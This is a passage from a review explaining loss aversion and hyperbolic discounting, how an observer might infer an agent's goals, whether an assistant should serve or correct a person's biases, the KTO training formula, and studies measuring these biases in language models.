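Both inequalities can hold only if k is above 1/3. If k is 1, C is between 25 and 40. For every k that satisfies both, C is above 20, so Alice values the café meal more than twice as highly as the doughnut she ate. An observer who assumed that she always picks what she values most would have concluded that she values the doughnut more.

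Beth's detour suggests that she expects to give in at the doughnut shop, since she would otherwise have no reason to walk further. An exponential discounter who wanted the café would take the short route, and so would a naive hyperbolic discounter.

Real choices are noisier, so the observer uses Bayes' rule to weigh the possibilities instead of eliminating them. The observer gives each combination of values, k and type (naive or sophisticated) a starting probability, multiplies it by the chance that such an agent would take the route observed, and rescales the results. The answer depends on which explanations the observer includes. Alice may not have known about the nearer doughnut shop, or she may have become hungrier as she walked. An observer who leaves out both possibilities will attribute their effects to hyperbolic discounting.

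Schultheis and colleagues work on the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the rewards but not the discount function. Their data are the moments at which an agent switches from one action to another. The agent switches when the value it places on the new action overtakes the value it places on the old one, so the two must be equal at the switch. Schultheis and colleagues therefore look for the discount function that brings the two values as close together as possible at every observed switch.

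The earlier example of 100 now or 150 in ten days shows the idea. Suppose someone offers an agent this choice every day, and the agent takes the 100 until day 10 and prefers to wait from then on. If it discounts hyperbolically with a single clock, then on day 10

100/(1 + 10k) = 150/(1 + 20k)

which gives k = 0.1. The generalised hyperbola has two parameters, so the observer would need at least two different switches.

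Schultheis and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents. One agent had to decide whether to spend its income or invest it while interest rates varied. It spent at first, then invested as it lowered its estimate of the risk that the run would end. When they added noise to the switching times, the method still gave roughly the right discount function. They haven't yet applied it to people.

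People may not fit the method's assumptions. Each simulated agent has a single clock, but an agent that restarts its clock every day would never switch in the example with 100 and 150. The observer would have to vary the amounts or the delays to measure its k.

### Telling goals from errors

Each of these methods assumes something about the agent. Evans and colleagues specify the kinds of mistakes it can make, and Schultheis and colleagues specify its rewards. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that no amount of data would make such assumptions unnecessary.

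Any behaviour is the joint product of a reward function and a way of planning, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour. An agent that maximises a reward acts the same as one that minimises the negative of that reward, or one that has no goals and follows a fixed list of instructions. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't distinguish these pairs, because they all predict the same actions in every environment.

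Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour isn't enough to identify its goal, because simplicity doesn't rule out some false explanations. For example, reversing the sign of both the goal and the planning makes a description barely longer. An assistant that adopted the reversed goal would work towards whatever the person least wanted. They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a good choice for the agent, and that observation alone can't supply them.

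Loss aversion gives a less extreme example. Suppose one person minds losing $100 as much as they would enjoy winning $225. Another cares equally about each dollar but always overestimates how bad a loss will be by a factor of 2.25. If value is linear in gains and in losses, the two make the same choice about every gamble. Likewise, β could describe how much someone cares about the future or a recurring failure to take it seriously. The observer can estimate λ and β precisely and still not know whether they are part of the person's goals.

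Other kinds of evidence can help, though each requires an assumption. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses asking people for their preferences, having experts demonstrate good choices, and measuring well-being directly. A survey might show that the first person in the example suffers much more after a loss than the second, but only someone who thinks that suffering matters would use the answer to choose between them.

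### Serving or correcting a person's biases

A system that acts for someone must choose values of λ and β for the objective it maximises, so it can't wait for the evidence to settle this question.

Benthall and Shekman approach the problem through the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees and lawyers who have a legal duty to act with loyalty and care for someone else. In law, loyalty can mean following the person's instructions (the obedience model) or using one's own judgement to do what is good for them (the best-interests model). They prefer the best-interests model for AI systems, because instructions to a complex system are never complete and its design can influence what people ask for. They mention an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident.

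A system that serves a person's loss aversion treats the pain of losing as real. Someone who loses $100 is disappointed as well as poorer. The survey finding that loss aversion is more common among people with high cognitive ability also suggests that it isn't just confusion. But loss aversion doesn't look like a settled desire when λ falls from 1.5 to below 1 because an experimenter changed the range of amounts. Many people also stop choosing dominated combinations once they see the combined results, which suggests that they regard some of their own choices as mistakes.

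The two views recommend different actions on the earlier bet, an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. An assistant that respects the person's loss aversion uses λ = 2.25 and declines the bet, while one that treats loss aversion as a mistake sets λ to 1 and accepts.

They may agree again if the assistant handles many such decisions. As in Samuelson's example, even an agent with λ = 2.25 would accept a hundred of these bets as a group, so the assistant can take them without deciding that the person's dislike of losses is an error. This works only if the person cares about the total, because someone who checks every result will feel about fifty losses.

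In Chen's model, a person may be right to refuse the bet even with λ = 1 if losing $100 would leave them unable to pay the rent. An assistant that saw only the refusal and corrected it as loss aversion could cause the catastrophe the person was avoiding. It should therefore find out what would happen after a loss before it changes λ.

The argument for serving a present-biased person's current choice is that today's self is as much the person as last week's, and may know more. An assistant that insisted on the healthy snack its user had ordered a week earlier would sometimes ignore a good reason to change. The argument for correction is that present-biased people can end up with results they never wanted on any date, like the naive agent that wrote its report on the last Saturday. An assistant that got such a person to start early would overrule their choice to delay, but would prevent a result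 of this kind.

Benthall and Shekman suggest that correcting time inconsistency may be a proper role for an adviser, and cite an argument by Puaschunder that it may even be a duty. They describe a system that learns a client's rewards by assuming one level of patience and then gives advice based on a higher one. Such advice can do more than correct an inconsistency. If a client has β = 0.7 and γ = 0.9 a year, setting β to 1 is enough to make the client's plans consistent over time. Raising γ to 0.97 as well would replace the client's patience with the adviser's, and a client who consistently prefers to spend early hasn't made a mistake.

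In some fields, the law has already settled the disagreement about λ. Under the prudent investor rule, which many American states have adopted, a trustee follows modern portfolio theory and aims for good returns relative to risk. According to Benthall and Shekman, the trustee doesn't have to consider measures of well-being other than money, so a beneficiary's distress at a temporary loss doesn't count. This simplifies the trustee's job, but the beneficiary isn't asked how much weight losses should get.

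Where no such rule applies, asking the person is the better default. A person can say in advance whether they want help keeping their plans, and can look at the likely total from a set of bets before deciding how much individual losses matter. Their answers may depend on whether the question mentions gains or losses, so the assistant should ask it both ways. Benthall and Shekman advise against letting a system keep learning its objective while it is in use, because it could then influence the answers it is learning from. If the answers conflict, or the person can't be asked, the assistant should correct only choices whose results the person would regret on every date, and otherwise leave λ and β unchanged.

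## Loss aversion and discounting in language models

A language model such as GPT-4o learns to continue text from an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it further to give answers people approve of. Loss aversion could be involved in two ways, neither of which implies the other. Developers can train the model with a formula borrowed from prospect theory, and the finished model can make loss-averse or present-biased choices when someone offers it gambles or delayed payments.

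### A training formula named after Kahneman and Tversky

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a method for the later stage of training. It learns from single answers, each marked as desirable or undesirable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method at the time, needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better.

For each answer, the method first calculates

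r = log(probability under the model in training / probability under the original model)

so r is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It then gives the answer a value:

v = w_D · σ(s · (r − z)) if the answer is desirable

v = w_U · σ(s · (z − r)) if it is undesirable

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and s sets how quickly the curve flattens. w_D is the weight on desirable answers and w_U the weight on undesirable ones. Training adjusts the model to raise the average value.

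The reference point z is the average of r over the answers the model currently gives, and it measures how far the model has drifted from the original. Calculating z exactly is slow, so the program pairs prompts with answers to other prompts in the same small batch, averages r over these mismatched pairs, and sets a negative average to zero. A desirable answer is above the reference point only if its probability has risen by more than this general drift.

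Unlike the 1992 value function, this one has no kink at the reference point, because w_D multiplies the value of a desirable answer on both sides of it. It also levels off. When s · (r − z) reaches 4, the slope is only 7% of its maximum, so answers that are already much more or much less likely than under the original model have little effect on training. Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the logistic curve because the power function made training numerically unstable. They left out probability weighting because people don't see the full range of answers a model might give.

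They argue that w_D and w_U act like λ once training has put every desirable answer above the reference point and every undesirable one below it. But both weights are 1 by default, which means no loss aversion. When there are more answers of one kind than the other, they recommend giving the desirable ones between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones. That corresponds to a λ between 0.67 and 1, although they suggest that more weight on undesirable answers may suit tasks such as preventing toxic output.

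In the original experiments, the method matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison it scored 53.5% on a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimisation. Removing the reference point lowered the method's score by 4 points. Halving w_D, so that undesirable answers counted twice as much as desirable ones, lowered it by 6.5 points and cut the score on a set of hard reasoning problems from 52.6% to 30.5%. The results support using a reference point and an S-shaped curve, but not a strong aversion to losses.

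Those comparisons are from 2024, and Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves concluded that no single formula of this kind is best in every setting. Later work has kept the method mainly for its practical advantages. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another training method, describes the two weights as a way to handle unbalanced data.

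### Why the formula doesn't make the model loss-averse

The gains and losses in this formula are changes in the probability of an answer. The value function represents how a person judges the model's answers, and the model never applies it to money. If people mark "accept" as the desirable answer to every favourable bet, training makes the model more likely to accept such bets, whatever the weights. If they prefer cautious answers, the model learns to give them, even when w_D and w_U are equal.

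The weights can matter when people disagree. Suppose 60% of them mark an answer as desirable and 40% as undesirable. Training then pushes the answer's probability up or down in proportion to 0.6 · w_D − 0.4 · w_U, which is negative when w_U is more than 1.5 times w_D. A model trained with w_U at 2.25 times w_D would therefore learn to avoid the answer even though most people approved of it. It would also avoid any other answer that divided people in this way, including a refusal to bet, so its aversion would be to controversial answers rather than to losing money.

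### Estimates of λ from gambles

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries that earlier researchers had used with people in Vietnam. They repeated each pair 256 times, for 8,960 choices per model in each condition. They then fitted a loss weight (λ), a curvature and a probability weighting to each model's answers. The table gives λ and the decision weight that the fitted formula puts on a 10% chance.

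| Model | λ | Weight on a 10% chance | Acceptable fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 16% | No |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 19% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.03% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 12% | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 13% | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 14% | Yes |
| People in Vietnam | 2.63 | 17% | – |

The values of 0.01 look like a limit of the fitting program's search range, and 4.00 may be another, so they shouldn't be read as measured preferences. Wang and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the open models and told GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash not to calculate expected values. Their estimates therefore describe quick answers, and an assistant allowed to do the arithmetic might choose differently.

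Models that can calculate seem to have weaker loss aversion. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) gave nine models choices between a sure amount and an even gamble, using sums from £0.20 to £12. Their estimates of λ range from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% where it had the lower. The 30 simulated participants in each condition are all runs of the same model, so differences between them show random variation in its answers rather than variation in a population.

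Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, asked GPT-4o to accept or reject coin flips that win $6 and lose between $2 and $10, and ran the test 100 times. The average λ was 1.09, which they describe as a very minor bias, but it may be no bias at all. The losses rise in steps of $1, and someone who maximises expected value accepts a possible loss of $5. If they then refuse the even bet at $6, the scoring method averages 6/5 and 6/6 and gives λ = 1.1. If they accept the even bet and refuse at $7, it gives 0.93. Any estimate between 0.93 and 1.1 could come from how a model breaks ties.

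The choice of formula also affects λ. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that when every outcome is a loss, the data reveal only the product of λ and decisiveness (how reliably the model picks the option it values more). Wang and colleagues' formula has no separate term for decisiveness, so their λ may partly reflect it. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), the best-fitting formula included a term for the tendency to take or avoid gambles regardless of the amounts. A model that avoids gambles in general could look loss-averse under a formula without this term.

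### Estimates of the discount function

The best-known result on discounting is in *Utility Engineering*, where Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have coherent preferences of their own. They asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 arriving in 1 to 60 months. The prompt presented the two options as states of the world and asked for only "A" or "B". For each delay, they estimated the sum that was equivalent to $1,000 now in the model's choices. For example, if that sum was $2,000 at 12 months, the model's discount function at that delay was 0.5.

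A hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Among the other models, the hyperbola fitted better as model size increased, and the exponential fitted worse. This trend applies only to models whose answers formed a consistent curve, because the main analysis excluded the rest. The comparison included only these two types of curve, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) raises the possibility that other families of functions describe AI agents better.

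Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but a hyperbolic shape alone can't show this, because the weight also depends on how steep the curve is. A hyperbolic agent with k = 0.1 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.14, while an exponential agent with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55.

Other researchers have found models' answers less orderly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models a choice between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, of roughly $25, $55 or $85. The later payment should become less attractive as the wait grows and more attractive as the premium grows. The fitted results for most models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern, so it makes little sense to ask whether those models discount hyperbolically or exponentially.

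*EconEvals* (2025) reports much more consistent choices. It asked 16 models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain their reasoning. Each question ran 20 times. A reliability score measured how closely a model's choices followed the annual interest rate that best fit them, and every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.80 out of 1. Newer models tended to score higher. In another test, the prompt stated the user's interest rate. Google had retired Gemini 1.5 Pro by then, but each of the other 15 models chose correctly at least 90% of the time.

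Models can evidently apply a discount rate they are given. Having room to reason may explain why their choices were more orderly here than in *Sparks of Rationality*, which asked only for a choice.

### Wording, order, stakes and consequences

λ doesn't reliably survive rewording. Wang and colleagues worked out which percentage each model associated with phrases such as "highly likely", then replaced the numbers in the lotteries with matching phrases. The curvature of most models' value functions stayed fairly stable, but λ and the probability weights shifted more. Larger models were steadier, though their estimates moved too.

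Marks and Vollberg found a similar instability when they asked models to rate how good or bad each outcome would feel. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion, when they rated outcomes one at a time. When two of the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the difference disappeared for GPT-5-nano and reversed for Kimi K2.5. The ratings also didn't reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did, so a tester can't use a model's reported feelings to estimate the λ in its decisions.

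Mazeika and colleagues checked that their general method gave similar results after translation, rephrasing and adding unrelated text. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, object that these changes leave the task the same. They embedded the choices in tasks such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post, and collected over 1.2 million decisions from five models. The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. They didn't repeat the discounting test, but a discount function is a set of such exchange rates, between money now and money later, so there is good reason to test it in different tasks.

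Most of these researchers vary the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one doesn't favour either side. But averaging over both orders can hide the habit, because a model that always picks the first option would appear exactly indifferent between all the options. Trhlik and colleagues found that about 80% of their country comparisons gave the same winner in both orders, and discounting studies should report the equivalent figure.

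These tests cover a narrow range of stakes. Marks and Vollberg's gambles stop at £12, and the immediate payment is always $1,000 in *Utility Engineering* and $100 in *EconEvals*. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) has a better design for testing the effect of stakes, because it multiplies both payments by the same factor and so keeps the ratio between them fixed. With eight ratios, twelve delays and eight factors, each condition has 768 prompts. If a model's choices change with the factor, a discount function fitted at one stake won't predict its choices at another.

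None of these gambles or payments is real to the model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences affect how well a model works in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first found the same coherent preferences in seven models, where a fitted ranking predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is close to chance. The models could have done better, since telling them to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

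Zhou and Ackerman measured effort, so the preferences might still affect how a model chooses between actions. The sponsor's money also existed only as a sentence in the prompt. A more direct test of λ would give an agent a budget that it needs for later steps of a task and let its bets change that budget. The tester would have to make sure that no loss could end the task, or the agent might be cautious for the same reason as Chen's.

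### What one conversation can't test

Suppose a tester asks a model to choose between 100 today and 150 in ten days, and then, in the same conversation, between 100 in 30 days and 150 in 40 days. A reversal would show only a failure of stationarity and wouldn't test time consistency, as with people who answer both questions in one sitting. The model's second answer may also depend on its first, which is still in its context. *Utility Engineering* is further from a test of time consistency, because one of its two options is always available now, and any reversal has to be inferred from the fitted curve.

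If a model has no memory, the tester can work out the rest without waiting. A new conversation on day 30 would offer 100 today or 150 in ten days, in the same words as on day 0. The same model will give the same answer, apart from random variation, so it satisfies time invariance. By Halevy's theorem, it can then be time-consistent only if it is stationary. A model that takes the 100 today but plans to wait at the later dates will therefore break its plan if nothing in the new conversation reminds it of that plan.

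An agent that keeps notes is different, because its plan can be part of the prompt on day 30. To test this, a researcher could have the agent record a plan, give it other work, and offer the choice again on day 30. In half the runs, the researcher would first delete the plan from the notes. If the agent waits only when it can read its plan, the notes work as a commitment. The researcher should use the same version of the model throughout, since another version could have different preferences for reasons unrelated to delay.

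### Preference or imitation

Language models might show loss aversion and hyperbolic discounting because their training text describes these patterns. Yechiam and Tarabeih tested this by adding abstracts of research on people to the prompt. GPT-4o's λ rose from 1.09 to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a meta-analysis in which Brown and colleagues found strong loss aversion. With an abstract by Yechiam and Zeif, who found almost none, λ was 1.04. The same abstracts moved Qwen2.5-72B's λ much less, to 1.17 and 1.05. But Yechiam and Tarabeih also instructed the models to answer using only the information provided, so the models may simply have followed that instruction.

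In another, more convincing experiment, they described an invented study of people's choices to the models and then asked the models for their own. Qwen copied the majority almost exactly. When most people in the study began refusing the coin flip at a possible loss of $4, which corresponds to λ = 1.75 under the scoring method, Qwen's average was 1.74. When most people began refusing only at $7, which corresponds to 0.93, Qwen's average was 0.93 or 0.94. GPT-4o moved in the same direction but less far. Whether the invented study had 43 participants or 10,583 made no significant difference.

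This shows that a description of human behaviour in the prompt can set a model's λ, but not that λ comes from imitation when the prompt contains no such description. GPT-4o's hyperbolic discounting could be imitation, since hyperbolic discounting is a standard finding about people. The fit improves with model size, but this could be because larger models have more coherent preferences or because they know the human pattern better.

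The stronger ratings for gains are harder to explain as copied experimental results, because people in the same kind of experiment rate gains and losses about equally. These ratings could still come from how people write about winning and losing. Marks and Vollberg found the same pattern in a version of Llama trained only to continue text, which suggests that later training isn't the only source, though they call this result preliminary.

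A researcher could separate these explanations by changing what models learn about people before testing them. One group of models would be trained further on documents reporting that people are strongly loss-averse, and another on documents reporting the opposite. Neither group would be told to behave like the people described. If λ were higher in the first group, imitation would be the likely cause. The test choices should use unfamiliar rewards, such as extra attempts at a task, so that the models couldn't repeat well-known examples about money.

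A clear result would help to predict when the model's λ will change. A developer who finds that a trading agent's loss aversion is copied should expect it to vary with the documents the agent reads, and should test the agent with those documents in its prompt. Even a clear result wouldn't show whether λ was a goal or an error, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.
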